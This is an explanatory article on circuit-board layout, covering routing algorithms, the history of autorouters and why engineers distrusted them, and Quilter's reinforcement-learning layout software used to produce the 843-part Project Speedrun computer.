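# Quilter's Project Speedrun: the 843-part computer laid out by AI that booted on the first try

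## How circuit boards are laid out, and earlier attempts to automate it

In December 2025 Quilter, a Los Angeles company that sells software for designing circuit boards, announced Project Speedrun, a Linux computer with 843 parts on two boards. Layout is the job of arranging the parts and drawing the copper that connects them. VentureBeat reported that Quilter's software did most of the layout and that people worked 38.5 hours, compared with the 428 that professional designers quoted. Both boards booted Debian, a version of Linux, on the first attempt.

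A printed circuit board is a layered sheet of insulator and copper that holds electronic parts and connects them. Nearly every electronic product contains at least one. TestConX's *Accelerate PCB Design Using AI and Machine Learning-Based Smart Router* (2020), a set of workshop slides, lists the usual design steps in order: collect the requirements, draw the circuit, plan the copper layers, write down the constraints, place the parts, and route the connections. Layout is the last two steps, after which the design goes to a factory.

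### From schematic to working board

A very small board might have a temperature-sensor chip, a capacitor, and a connector for the cable to the device that reads the temperature. The chip has four pins, for power, ground, data, and a clock signal that times the data. The connector has the same four. The capacitor has two pins, connected to power and ground, and stores a small amount of charge near the chip.

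An engineer starts with the schematic, a diagram that shows a circuit's parts and which pins connect, but not where the parts go on the board. A set of pins that must all be connected is called a net. This circuit has ten pins in four nets. The power and ground nets have three pins each, and the data and clock nets have two each. A three-pin net needs two connections and a two-pin net needs one, so the board needs six in total.

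The engineer also chooses the number of copper layers (two is enough here) and the trace/space, meaning the narrowest copper line and gap the layout may use. The industry measures both in mils, or thousandths of an inch. Six mils for each is common and cheap.

Now the diagram has to become a physical layout. The first step is placement, which means deciding where each part sits. The connector goes at the edge of the board because a cable has to reach it, and the capacitor goes right beside the chip's power pin. The second step is routing, which means drawing the copper lines, called traces, that make the six connections. If the connector has data and clock in the opposite order from the chip, their traces have to cross, and traces on the same layer can't cross without touching. So one of them drops through a via, a plated hole that carries a connection from one copper layer to another, runs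 along the underside, and comes back up through a second via.

The design program then runs a design rule check (DRC), an automatic test that the geometry obeys the rules on widths, gaps and holes. *PCBWorld* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for routing programs, uses 38 such checks from KiCad, a free and widely used design program. A single violation is enough to keep a board from going to the factory. The DRC tests only geometric rules, so the board would still pass if someone had put the capacitor at the far end from the chip.

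In fabrication, factory machines etch away the unwanted copper on each layer, press the layers together, and drill and plate the holes. In assembly, another machine sets the parts on dabs of solder paste, and an oven melts the paste. Engineers then power and test the new board for the first time, a step called bring-up. If the board fails and can't be repaired with a soldering iron, the engineer fixes the layout, orders a corrected second version, called a respin, and pays for fabrication and assembly again.

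Anyone with a little practice could lay out the sensor board in an afternoon. VentureBeat puts layout at four to eight weeks for a moderately complex board and three months or more for a computer. The difference comes mostly from the number of pins and how tightly they are packed. *Algorithmic Studies on PCB Routing* (Yan, 2010), a University of Illinois dissertation, describes chips with as many as 2,000 pins and boards with more than ten thousand nets on up to 20 layers. The pins of such a chip form a dense grid under its body, and once the outer rows have their traces, those traces block the inner pins on the top layer. Engineers solve this with a fanout, a pattern of short traces and vias that brings the connections out from under the chip. Yan treats this as a separate problem, which he calls escape routing, because it usually determines how many layers the whole board needs.

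### Why the shape of the copper matters

A line connecting two parts on a schematic becomes a metal strip, or trace, on the board, with a length, a width and other traces nearby. If a sensor's data changes slowly, almost any path will do. The path matters more between a processor and its memory, where voltages switch in a fraction of a nanosecond. Signals cross ordinary board material at roughly 15 centimetres per nanosecond, so the voltage at the near end of a long trace has already changed while the far end has not.

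In that situation what matters is the trace's impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in the moving edge. It depends on the width of the trace, its height above the nearest sheet of copper, and the insulator in between. A uniform trace has the same impedance all the way along. Where the impedance changes from Z₁ to Z₂, part of the edge bounces back, and the fraction is

(Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁).

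When a connection's impedance steps from 50 ohms to 75, a fifth of the signal reflects back, and after a few reflections the receiver may misread a bit. Yan notes that a via in the middle of a route causes reflection and ringing, which can seriously damage signal integrity (whether fast signals arrive clean enough and on time). Board designers therefore try hard to keep a fast net on one layer between its two ends. Chip routers change layers whenever a wire turns a corner, which is one of Yan's reasons for saying that chip-routing methods don't carry over to boards.

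Each signal's current also has to return through ground, so it flows in a loop. For fast signals, the return current flows in the nearest sheet of ground copper, directly underneath the trace. A slot in that sheet forces the return current to go around it, which makes the loop bigger, and a bigger loop radiates more and picks up more noise. This can happen even when the trace above the slot meets the rules for width and spacing.

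Crosstalk also limits how close together traces can run. Two parallel traces act as a weak capacitor and a weak transformer, so a fast signal change on one produces a small pulse on the other, which grows as the gap narrows. A gap that any factory can etch may still be far too narrow between a clock line and a sensitive analog input.

The capacitor helps keep the supply voltage steady. Digital chips draw current in bursts, and the inductance L of the path from the supply resists sudden changes in current, causing a voltage drop of L × ΔI/Δt. A centimetre of thin trace with no copper sheet beneath it has an inductance of very roughly 10 nanohenries. If a processor's current jumps by a tenth of an amp in one nanosecond, the voltage drop along that centimetre is 10 × 0.1 / 1 = 1 volt, from a supply that may be only 3.3 volts. A capacitor a couple of millimetres away supplies the burst and refills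 more slowly afterwards. The little sensor draws far less current, but its capacitor belongs next to the power pin for the same reason.

Trace length also matters because a memory chip sends many bits at once alongside a timing signal, and they have to arrive together. At 15 centimetres per nanosecond, a bit on a trace 15 millimetres longer than its neighbours arrives a tenth of a nanosecond late, so designers add wiggles to the shorter traces until the lengths match. USB and many other fast links use a differential pair, two wires that carry opposite copies of one signal. The receiver subtracts one copy from the other, which cancels interference that hits both wires equally, but this only works well if the wires run side by side.

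An engineer can write much of this down as constraints, such as a maximum difference in length between certain nets, and modern design programs can check the constraints they are given. But someone has to know which nets need constraints, which a bare list of connections doesn't show.

### Lee's algorithm on a small grid

Routing seemed the part of layout best suited to a computer. In 1961 C. Y. Lee, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a method for finding a path between two points on a grid. The chapter *Maze routing* in the textbook *Electronic Design Automation* still calls it perhaps the most widely used routing algorithm. Lee's method treats the board as a maze of grid cells, each as wide as one trace plus the required gap, so traces in neighbouring cells can't break the spacing rule.

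Here is a one-layer board of five rows and seven columns. The first net has to join S to T, and the second has to join P to Q. The three cells marked # are an obstacle, perhaps a slot in the board. The numbers show the grid after the program has worked on the first net.

```
        col 1  2  3  4  5  6  7
row 1       P  2  3  4  5  6  Q
row 2       S  1  2  #  6  7  T
row 3       1  2  3  #  7  .  .
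row 4       2  3  4  #  .  .  .
row 5       3  4  5  6  7  .  .
```

Sait and Youssef (1995), in *Grid Routing*, a set of university lecture slides, split the method into three phases. In the filling phase, the program writes a 1 in every empty cell next to S, then a 2 in every empty cell next to a 1, and so on. Diagonal cells don't count as neighbours, and the pins of other nets count as obstacles. Filling stops when it reaches T at the eighth step.

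In the retrace phase the program walks backwards from T, always to a cell with the next lower number. T has one neighbour marked 7, in row 2, column 6. From there it can step to either of two 6s. A common rule is to keep going straight where possible, which leads left to column 5, and then the only 5 is directly above. The 4 and the 3 follow along the top row. At the 3 there is another choice; going straight gives the 2 in column 2, then the 1 below it, then S. Finally, in the clearance phase, the program erases all the numbers and marks the cells of the new wire as obstacles for every later net:

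```
        col 1  2  3  4  5  6  7
row 1       P  *  *  *  *  .  Q
row 2       S  *  .  #  *  *  T
row 3       .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 4       .  .  .  #  .  .  .
row 5       .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

This procedure finds a shortest path whenever any path exists. That guarantee holds for only one net at a time, though, and here the first net's wire blocks the second net. P sits in a corner with S below it and the new wire to its right. There is no empty cell in which to write a 1, so the program reports that the connection can't be made. Making other choices during the retrace wouldn't help, because every eight-step path passes through the gap above the obstacle, and any wire from S to that gap walls off P's corner.

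Both nets fit if they are routed in the other order. P to Q goes first, straight along the top row in six steps. S can then still reach T by going down, along the bottom row and up again, in twelve steps, four more than when it was routed first. It is hard to know the right order beforehand. A popular rule of thumb is to route the shortest nets first, but it doesn't help here because both pairs of pins are six cells apart, measured in horizontal and vertical steps.

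Sometimes no routing order works. Sait and Youssef draw a case in which the best route for net *a* blocks net *b*, and the best route for *b* blocks *a*. Both nets fit only if each takes a worse route. A program that finds the shortest path for each net in turn will therefore fail, whichever net it routes first. A second copper layer would solve the problem in the small grid above, and real boards use extra layers to avoid many of these conflicts, but layers cost money and each crossing needs vias.

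### From the maze to Specctra

Lee's method also needed a lot of time and memory. The time to fill the grid grows with the square of the path's length, and the memory grows with the number of cells. *A Comparison and Analysis of Vintr's Global Routing Algorithm with the Lee Routing Algorithm* (Chesley, 1985), a US Air Force master's thesis, calculates the number of cells for a typical board of the time. Wires 50 mils wide with 50-mil gaps make cells of 100 mils, so an 8-by-10-inch board with two layers has 16,000 cells. That was more than Chesley's Apple microcomputer could hold, so he settled for a smaller board cut into four pieces. The narrowest lines on Quilter's computer are 2 mils wide. With 2-mil gaps, cells would be 4 mils wide, and Chesley's 8-by-10-inch board would need five million of them on every layer.

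Some of the early improvements made the search use less memory or time. Sheldon Akers noticed that to retrace the path, the program only has to distinguish the previous cell from the next one, so it can write 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2 instead of ever larger numbers and store each cell in two bits. Frank Hadlock's version counts only the steps that lead away from the target. If two pins are M steps apart and the path makes d steps in the wrong direction, its length is M + 2d, because each wrong step has to be undone later. In the grid above, the path from S to T makes one wrong step (up into the top row), so its length is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8, the same as the ripple found. The route along the bottom makes three wrong steps, so its length is 12. The program explores cells with few wrong steps first, so it fills far less of the board. Jiri Soukup's variant heads straight for the target and spreads out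 only when it hits something. Sait and Youssef give a claimed speed-up of 10 to 50 times for this variant, though its paths may not be the shortest.

None of this helps P, which is still trapped in its corner. Akers suggested a partial remedy, which was to make the program prefer cells beside an existing obstacle, so that wires run along the obstacles and leave the middle of the board open. The more powerful idea was rip-up and reroute, in which the program removes wires that are in the way and lays them again somewhere else.

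An early example comes from Racal-Redac, a British maker of board-design software. *A Method for Gridless Routing of Printed Circuit Boards* (Finch, Mackenzie and colleagues, 1985) describes a program that routes without cells. It starts from a pin and pushes the sides of a rectangle outwards until they meet an obstacle, then repeats this from the rectangle's free edges until a rectangle touches the target. Memory use therefore depends on how many things are on the board rather than on how fine the lines are.

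When the program finds no legal path for a net, it lays an illegal one over other wires and adds a penalty to the net's score. On the next pass it rips up and reroutes each net, starting with those that have the highest scores. Running over a wire laid earlier in the same pass carries a larger penalty than running over one left from the pass before. On the small grid, P's wire would first run illegally over the S–T wire. When the program next rerouted S and T, a penalty worth more than four cells would push their wire down to the bottom row, and both nets would be legal.

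Finch and colleagues tried it on a real two-layer board with 285 connections. In a single pass without any illegal wires, the program made 96.8% of them in 13 minutes, leaving nine for a person to finish. With illegal wires allowed, 95.1% of the connections were valid after the first pass and 100% after the second. Two cleanup passes then cut the number of vias from 93 to 83.

Specctra, which the Californian firm Cooper & Chyan Technology released in 1989, made this style of routing standard. The trade column I-Connect007's *Planning Your Best Route* calls it the first gridless router. It may not have been the first, since the Racal-Redac paper is four years older and Electronic Design's *New Design Tools Can Make Your Analog Layouts "Shape Up"* credits Racal-Redac with the basic algorithms. Specctra's advantage was its wide adoption. Many layout programs could send their boards to it, according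 to another I-Connect007 column, and it came with a language for describing a design. The *SPECCTRA Design Language Reference* was written for programmers who needed to translate boards into and out of that language, and its keywords include one for the average length of a pair of traces. A router that reads such rules can try to follow them. Cadence, a large design-software company, bought Cooper & Chyan in 1997, for about $400 million by Quilter's account.

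Later routers could push existing traces aside to make room for a new one, and they added final passes to straighten wires and spread them out. Topological routers, a newer generation, can run traces at any angle. Routers had improved a great deal. The column that mentions Specctra's popularity also describes an older router that ran on a minicomputer over a weekend and had finished half the board by Monday morning.

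### Why engineers still routed by hand

In 2014 Chris Gammell, an electronics engineer, sold a T-shirt with the words "Never trust the autorouter." This distrust was common. The I-Connect007 column about Specctra lists the objections its author hears most: setting up the program takes as long as routing the board by hand, cleaning up afterwards takes longer than the routing, the result is ugly, the program is hard to control, and designers don't trust it. Some of these objections come from habit and taste, since ugly traces can carry a signal well. The complaint about set-up is harder to dismiss, because set-up consists largely of typing in electrical constraints that an experienced designer already knows.

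I-Connect007's *The Metamorphosis of the PCB Router* puts routing at up to 30% of a designer's time on a complex board, so even a program that routed flawlessly and instantly would save no more than that.

A large part of the remainder is placement. The classic autorouter started with every part already in position, and if the parts were badly placed, no amount of ripping up and rerouting would make the traces fit. Finch and colleagues wrote in 1985 that the only real test of a placement was to try routing it, so a designer had to place the parts, route the board, look at what failed, move some parts and start again. They offered their fast single-pass mode to help with that loop, but a person still had to move the parts. Song and colleagues' 2026 benchmark still gives every program a board with its parts fixed in place.

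Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) reports that one designer on a KiCad forum considers placement the hard problem, and says autorouters have produced acceptable results from good placements for thirty years. If so, bad placement caused a fair amount of what engineers have blamed on routers. They would still have reason to distrust a tool that can't move the parts, because it can't fix a bad placement.

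The more serious objection is that an autorouted board can pass the design rule check and still have electrical faults. If the sensor board's capacitor were at the wrong end, next to the connector, an autorouter would still make all six connections, and the check would find nothing wrong with the widths or gaps. But the chip may misbehave whenever it draws a burst of current, because the capacitor that stores charge for it is too far away to help. On a faster board, a trace over a slot in the ground copper or a clock line too close to a quiet signal line can cause faults that the check also misses. Yan wrote in 2010, two decades after Specctra, that to the best of his knowledge no mature router, commercial or academic, handled the physical constraints of high-performance boards well. Quilter lists much the same hidden faults in its own history of autorouters. The company has an interest in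 criticising older tools, but Yan had no product to sell, and the physics is standard.

For these reasons, completion rate, the usual measure of a router, is a poor one. It is the share of required connections that a routing program makes. It is easy to count, and customers have long used it to compare products. In an interview with I-Connect007, a routing specialist mentioned customers' benchmarks with completion rates of 98% against 70%, and attributed the gap mainly to the thoroughness of topological routing.

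The percentage of connections made can be misleading when it is close to 100%. A board missing one connection may be as unusable as a board missing fifty, and the missing connections tend to be the hardest to make because their paths are blocked. On the sensor board, five connections out of six is 83%, but nothing works if the sixth is the chip's ground pin. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Freerouting, a free rule-based autorouter, on ten large open-source boards. Freerouting made 91.8% of the connections on average, but only three boards were complete and free of rule violations. Nine of the ten original designs passed the same test with their existing routing. On ten medium-sized boards, Freerouting averaged 99% of connections, but only about two-thirds of its attempts were complete and free of violations.

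A person can finish the missing connections by hand, and this is often worthwhile. Whether it is depends on how many wires they have to remove to fit the last few, which the completion percentage doesn't measure.

Even a 100% completion rate is weak evidence that a board will work. DeepPCB, which sells automatic layout, published figures for more than 32,000 completed routing jobs in its *PCB Autorouter Benchmark 2026* (2026). The median completion rate was 100% and the mean was 95.6%, but the analysis counts connections and, by its own description, considers no constraints beyond the design rules. Song and colleagues wrote the same year that rule-based routers rarely complete complex production boards from end to end.

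A router can complete every connection on a board without routing them all correctly, and the completion rate doesn't measure the difference. Zhang and colleagues' router, which uses a language model to plan the routes, made all 55 connections on a board with a USB port. The two USB data lines are a differential pair, and in the original design they run side by side. The router didn't account for pairs, so it treated the lines as two unrelated nets and sent them along separate paths. Zhang and colleagues scored the design file and didn't build the board, which might well have worked over a short distance at USB's slower speeds.

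## Quilter's approach: layout as a game scored by physics

Sergiy Nesterenko, Quilter's founder, was an avionics intern at SpaceX in 2014, and one of his first tasks was to design a circuit board. *A New Era for Electronics Design*, a post by Quilter investor Index Ventures, says the design took weeks of manual work and that a board once caught fire in his hands. He later worked on keeping the electronics in the second stages of Falcon rockets running under radiation. In *Automating Circuit Board Design Using Reinforcement Learning w Sergiy Nesterenko*, a March 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that SpaceX had a few dozen layout specialists, who could support only flight computers, radios and similar boards. Engineers like him, who needed boards for testing, did their own layouts, which could easily take half their time.

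Nesterenko started Quilter in 2019 to make cheap sensors for factories. The plan then changed to analysing the data from such sensors, and later to analysing the reliability of circuit boards. After almost a year, he asked himself why he should analyse boards if he could design them correctly in the first place.

Benchmark, an early investor in eBay and Uber, led a $10 million funding round in early 2024, Cherney reported for Reuters in *Quilter raises $10 million for AI-powered circuit board design*. Index Ventures led a $25 million round in October 2025, bringing the total to $40 million by Quilter's count. Other backers include Coatue, Root Ventures and Lip-Bu Tan, a chip industry veteran. Tony Fadell, who led the development of the iPod at Apple, announced his own investment alongside Project Speedrun, VentureBeat reported.

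The first board that Quilter's software laid out on its own was a copy of the Arduino Uno, a simple computer board with a public schematic that is popular with hobbyists. Quilter's *Quiltuino Uno* (2023) reports that people drew the board's outline and fixed the connectors' positions so that existing accessories would still fit, and the software did the rest. The software tried thousands of layouts in about an hour and presented the best one. Quilter had a factory make a version from September 2022, which booted and ran a short program.

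For 2024, Quilter's *Preparing an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) lists a test board that reads from and writes to 32 accelerometers (motion sensors) at the same time. Quilter's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) describes this type of board as closer to what customers submit than the Speedrun computer is. In March 2024, Nesterenko said on the podcast that anyone who submitted a computer motherboard probably wouldn't even get a completed result.

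### Learning from a score that comes at the end

Quilter's software uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good ones. It needs no examples to copy. Nesterenko described it to VentureBeat as a game in which the program places parts and routes traces one decision at a time, and gets feedback on whether the design meets electromagnetic, thermal and manufacturing constraints.

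The state of this game is the unfinished board, with its outline, the parts and copper already in place, and the connections still to make. An action is a single move, such as placing a part. The reward is the score, which may be given only when the board is finished. A policy gives each possible action a probability in each state, and training changes the policy.

The temperature-sensor board from the previous section is small enough to work through. Suppose the chip and connector are in place and only two decisions remain. The program first puts the capacitor beside the chip or beside the connector. Then it routes the data line, either on the top layer, where the clock line blocks it, or along the underside through two vias. At the end, the program gets 1 point if every connection is complete and the capacitor is close to the chip's power pin, and 0 otherwise.

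An untrained program picks each option half the time, so the four possible boards are equally likely and the average score is 0.25. A simple learning rule keeps a number x for the first decision and puts the capacitor beside the chip with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

At the start x is 0, so p is one half. If the capacitor went beside the chip, the rule adds (score − 0.25) × (1 − p) to x after the game. If it went beside the connector, the rule subtracts (score − 0.25) × p. Here are the changes after one game of each kind:

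| Capacitor | Data line | Score | Change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside chip | Underside | 1 | +0.375 |
| Beside chip | Top layer | 0 | −0.125 |
| Beside connector | Underside | 0 | +0.125 |
| Beside connector | Top layer | 0 | +0.125 |

Together they raise x to 0.5 and p to about 62%. The program got no score when it placed the capacitor, but the final scores still made the better placement more likely. The same arithmetic makes the underside route 62% likely, so the program now produces a good board 39% of the time instead of 25%.

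When the capacitor was beside the chip and the data line was on the top layer, the rule lowered the rating of a good placement because a later move was bad. Such mistakes average out over many games, but a real board takes far more than two moves, and each is rated by the same final score. In a Stanford dissertation, Goldie says reinforcement learning was slow to reach real-world problems partly because it is hard to attribute reward to individual steps.

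This is a textbook learning rule, and Quilter hasn't said which rule it uses. But the general idea fits what Nesterenko told VentureBeat, that training changes "the probability of choosing a certain action based on that experience." In a large system, a neural network computes the probabilities from the state, so what the program learns about capacitors on one board can carry over to another.

The later consequences of a decision matter a lot in layout. Quilter quotes one of its engineers, Fayaz Rahman, who calls the company's router "very sequential" and says it can't really backtrack. A wide power trace placed early may take the space its neighbours need, and a sheet of power copper may block the traces that have to get out from under a chip. The rip-up-and-reroute programs of the 1980s dealt with this by removing the wires in the way. A router that can't do that has to make good early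 decisions, and a program that learns from final scores can get better at making them.

Quilter calls its software the first reinforcement-learning engine for board layout, but the AI company InstaDeep also had an early one, DeepPCB, by April 2020. InstaDeep's chief executive discussed the platform in TWIML AI's *Automating Electronic Circuit Design with Deep RL with Karim Beguir* (2020).

### What the software calculates instead of learning

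A program can calculate the answer to some layout decisions directly. Quilter uses learning where the search is hard and other methods elsewhere, according to Quilter's *The PCB Autorouter Was the Right Idea* (2026). Computational geometry answers questions about shapes, such as whether two pieces of copper overlap, and can narrow the search. Classical solvers calculate physical quantities from equations. Quilter uses exact algorithms wherever they work better than a trained network.

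For example, a common approximation for a fast trace with an impedance of 50 ohms on ordinary board material gives a width of about 8 mils if the ground copper is 5 mils below, and about 17 mils if it is 10 mils below. Calculating these widths directly saves the many trials a neural network would need to learn to guess them. Since April 2026 the software has used Simbeor, a commercial solver, for this calculation, according to Quilter's *Changelog*. The software calculates the gap between the two wires of a differential pair in the same way. For power nets, it calculates how wide a trace must be to carry the current without overheating.

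The calculation only helps if the software has identified the nets that need it. Before a job starts, the software looks for clues in the schematic and the board file, in a step Quilter calls Circuit Comprehension. A capacitor between a chip's pin and ground probably belongs next to that pin. Two nets in a suitable class whose names end in P and N are probably a differential pair. The engineer then corrects the list and fills in what's missing, such as the largest current on each power net. If nobody enters a current, Quilter assumes 200 milliamps for nets below 3 volts and 500 for those above.

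The software routes any net that has no constraint as an ordinary slow signal, so an engineer still has to notice if an important net is missing from the list. This was one of the chores that made older autorouters unpopular, and automatic detection shortens it.

### What a Physics Rule Check tests

Quilter adds its own Physics Rule Checks (PRCs) to the ordinary design rule check. PRCs test whether the layout meets the listed electrical constraints. The software creates a set of PRCs for each constraint and reports the results for every candidate layout. The table shows the main checks, with acceptable ranges from the example messages in Quilter's documentation. The limits may differ for a particular board.

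| Constraint | What the check measures | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitor at a power pin | Distance between the pins | Up to 1 cm |
| Capacitor at a power pin | Layer changes on the path between them | At most 1 |
| Differential pair | Difference in length between the two wires | Up to 1 cm |
| Differential pair | Length over which the gap is wrong by more than 10% | Up to 1 cm |
| Trace with a set impedance | Share of its length where the width is wrong by more than 10% | Up to 10% |
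| Power net | Share of its length that heats up by more than 20 °C | Up to 10% |

Another check tests whether there is unbroken ground copper under a fast trace, except close to its ends.

These checks would catch some faults that a completion rate misses. If the sensor board's capacitor were two centimetres from the chip, the layout would pass the design rule check but fail the PRC. A USB pair whose wires took separate paths would fail on spacing.

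However, the example limits are rather loose. By the rough calculation in the previous section, a centimetre of thin trace with no copper beneath it could lower a fast processor's supply voltage by a volt, yet a capacitor 9 millimetres away would pass the distance check. A centimetre of extra length in one wire of a pair delays its signal by about 0.07 nanoseconds. That hardly matters for slow USB, but at 5 gigabits per second it is a third of the time one bit lasts.

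The company has also described its scoring in grander terms than these checks support. When it announced the October 2025 funding, Quilter (2025) wrote of building high-fidelity physics engines and programs that learn directly from physics evaluations. In the trade magazine article *For the First Time, AI Designs a Computer*, Nijhawan (2026) wrote that the software evaluates signal integrity, power, heat and electromagnetic coupling together while it places and routes. But on a help page from around mid-2025, a few months before Project Speedrun, Quilter explained that most PRCs are geometric and follow the practices of experienced layout engineers, and that full simulations of signals, power, interference and heat were not yet fully integrated.

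The help page is more specific, so it is probably the better guide to what the software did in 2025. By that account, "scored by physics" mostly meant scored by rules based on physics. Quilter criticises older autorouters for relying on fixed rules. Its software instead calculates the right widths and gaps for each board, then measures the finished copper against them. But it doesn't solve the equations for the electric and magnetic fields across a whole board each time it tries a layout.

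In August 2026 Quilter released a feature that calculates the voltage lost across the copper sheets that carry power. Engineers can use it to review a layout, and the company plans to use the results later in designing the sheets.

It is also unclear when the checks happen. Quilter wrote in September 2026 that they run while the software is generating candidates, but its documentation describes them as validating each constraint after the layout run. Both could be true if some calculations steer the layout and a fuller report follows. What the program learns depends on which checks count towards the reward, because training doesn't teach it to avoid a fault that has no effect on the reward. The documentation lists no separate check for crosstalk between unrelated traces, for instance, though the September post mentions one for coupling between differential pairs.

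Quilter doesn't claim that a board which passes every PRC will work or meet the legal limits on radio interference. It leaves review, bring-up and laboratory testing to the engineer.

### Why the software tries so many layouts

Only routing shows whether a placement is good, so Quilter's software has to fully route every promising placement to compare it with the others. This takes much more computing than a single workstation offers, so Quilter runs many layouts at a time on rented cloud machines. Customers with secret designs can run the software on their own cloud servers, which need graphics processors with at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

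Trying many layouts also makes up for a policy that is often wrong, because a customer needs only one good layout. If each attempt had a 5% chance of producing a usable board, a hundred independent attempts would have a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of producing at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, since they share the same board and the same trained network, and if the board is too crowded, all of them will fail.

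The software generates dozens or hundreds of candidate layouts per job and ranks them. Quilter's *The First RL Engine for PCB Layout* lists the criteria: the share of pins routed, violations of the manufacturing rules (none allowed), PRC results, how well the layout fits a real factory's capabilities, and how sparingly it uses layers, vias and trace length. Completion rate comes first, although Quilter argues at length that it was the wrong goal for autorouters; it makes more sense as one of several tests.

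Quilter says that it solves placement and routing as one coupled problem, but the way it numbers candidates suggests that the two steps are more loosely coupled. Since September 2026, the software has numbered them so that 3.1 and 3.2 share a placement but come from different routers. It seems to finish a placement before routing it, and the routing result shows how good the placement was. This is still a big change from the classic autorouter, which couldn't move the parts.

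### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Nesterenko gave VentureBeat three reasons for not training a neural network on boards that people have designed. People make many errors, and according to Quilter's research, only about 10% of first versions work correctly. Large companies keep the best designs secret. And a program that learns from people would be limited to human performance.

As evidence, Quilter points to the Go programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The first AlphaGo learned from human games, and a version of it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a comparison network on human games, which played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

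The program that beat Lee Sedol at Go started from human games, improved by playing against itself, and became better than the people it first learned from. A layout program could likewise start from human boards and use scores to improve on them. The Go results therefore don't show that human examples impose a limit; they limit only a program that does nothing but imitate. The argument from errors is also weaker than it sounds, since a product's final board lacks most of the first version's faults. Secrecy is the strongest of the three reasons, because nobody can train on designs they can't get.

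The bigger problem with the comparison is that a circuit board has no score that is both exact and quick to compute. The rules of Go are exact, and a computer can score a finished game almost instantly and without error, so a program that gets better at winning by those rules gets better at Go. A detailed simulation of the fields on a complex board can take hours, and Quilter says its model learns from millions of practice layouts (VentureBeat's headline has billions of games). At an hour each, one million simulations would take a single computer 114 years. The score therefore has to come from faster approximations, and a program can get better at satisfying an approximation without making better boards. If 9 millimetres passes the capacitor check just as well as 1 millimetre does, the program scores no higher for choosing 1.

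A program that learns this way is limited by the accuracy of its score rather than the skill of human designers, and Quilter could raise that limit with better simulation. Its results so far are well short of AlphaGo Zero's. Quilter tells customers in its documentation that the software typically can't design or optimize boards as well as skilled people. It recommends the software for its speed and compares it to a junior engineer.

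Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an endless supply of suitable practice, because its opponent was always as good as it was. A layout program has no opponent, so it needs boards to practise on. Quilter generates artificial ones, but its statements about whether it also uses customers' designs don't quite agree. One company page says its models are trained entirely on synthetic data and never on users' design files. But its terms for the free version allow training on what users submit, and its 2026 article on autorouters confirms that it does this. It doesn't train on paying customers' designs. A possible explanation, based on the September 2026 post, is that the company uses free users' designs to generate new practice problems and doesn't teach the software to reproduce their layouts. The schematic of a real board is a useful problem even if the program never sees how a person laid it out.

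Quilter hasn't published the structure of its neural networks, how they represent a board, the training algorithm or the weight of each part of the reward. It also hasn't published a comparison of its full system with one that uses the same solvers and computing power but an untrained policy. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how much of a layout's quality comes from learning and how much from ordinary calculation and a large number of attempts.

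### Which boards it can handle

VentureBeat reported in December 2025 that Quilter's software was limited to roughly 10,000 pins and signals of about 10 gigahertz. The most complex boards have more than 100,000 connections, and advanced radar can work at 100 gigahertz. Nesterenko acknowledged that on some boards the software wouldn't make enough progress to be worth the cleanup an engineer does by hand before the layout goes to the factory.

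The current documentation is more cautious. It recommends the software for boards with fewer than 5,000 pins, signals below 6 gigahertz, and no more than 48 volts and 10 amps. It advises laying out very dense boards by hand. A recommended range is normally narrower than what a program can attempt, so these limits don't necessarily mean the software got worse. The page has no date, but Quilter's article on autorouters, updated in November 2026, refers readers to it for the latest capabilities.

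The 6-gigahertz figure comes from how the software calculates impedance. It uses a quasi-static approximation, which ignores the time fields take to spread across the small gap between a trace and its ground copper. The approximation works well when the wavelength is much longer than the gap. At 6 gigahertz the wavelength on a board is about 2.5 centimetres, and the approximation becomes less reliable as the wavelength gets shorter.

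Some limits concern what the software can draw. As of late 2026, it uses only through-vias, which run from one face of the board to the other and take up space on every layer. Very dense boards also need blind vias, which stop at an inner layer, and buried vias, which connect only inner layers. Quilter is still developing both. According to its documentation, length matching for groups of signals, which fast memory needs, is still in internal testing.

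Quilter has eased other limits since Project Speedrun. Until it introduced automatic fanouts in the spring of 2026, customers had to draw any fanouts themselves before submitting a board (Quilter, 2026). In September the company added a new kind of router, which it says completes more connections and routes them better. So far, that router works only on boards with fewer than 400 pins.

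## 2025: the computer Quilter chose and what people prepared

For Project Speedrun, Quilter took the circuit of an existing small computer and laid out the boards again. NXP, a Dutch chip maker, sells the computer as an evaluation kit so that engineers can try its i.MX 8M Mini processor before they design a product with it. NXP sells the processor for products such as video doorbells, thermostats and soundbars, according to its *Evaluation Kit Based on i.MX 8M Mini Applications Processors*. The kit costs $543 on NXP's product page, *Evaluation Kit for the i.MX 8M Mini Applications Processor*.

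### Two boards with 843 parts

The kit has two boards. The smaller one, a system-on-module (SOM), holds the processor, memory and storage. It plugs into a baseboard, which has the connectors and their circuits. NXP's *i.MX 8M Mini LPDDR4 EVK Board Hardware User's Guide* lists the SOM as 2 by 2 inches and the baseboard as 4 by 4.2 inches, each with eight copper layers. Quilter's version has the same split and layer count, with 843 parts and 5,141 pins across both boards. The table gives the main specifications from Quilter's project page, *Project Speedrun*.

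| | Board | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | SOM | Four Arm Cortex-A53 cores at 1.8 GHz |
| Memory | SOM | 2 GB of LPDDR4, with 32 data lines |
| Storage | SOM | 32 GB of eMMC flash, plus a 32 MB flash chip |
| Network | Baseboard | Gigabit Ethernet |
| Audio | Baseboard | 24-bit, 192 kHz converter and a 3.5 mm jack |
| Expansion | Baseboard | M.2 slot with PCI Express, a fast link for add-on cards |
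| Trace/space | Both | 2 mils on the SOM, 3.5 mils on the baseboard |

NXP's baseboard also has two USB-C ports (one of which powers the board), a microSD slot, and connectors for a camera and a display. The processor has no HDMI output, so the kit comes with an adapter card that converts the display signal.

Quilter describes the 32 GB of storage as an upgrade from a 16 GB part in the reference design. NXP had made the same change in a revised version of the kit by 2021.

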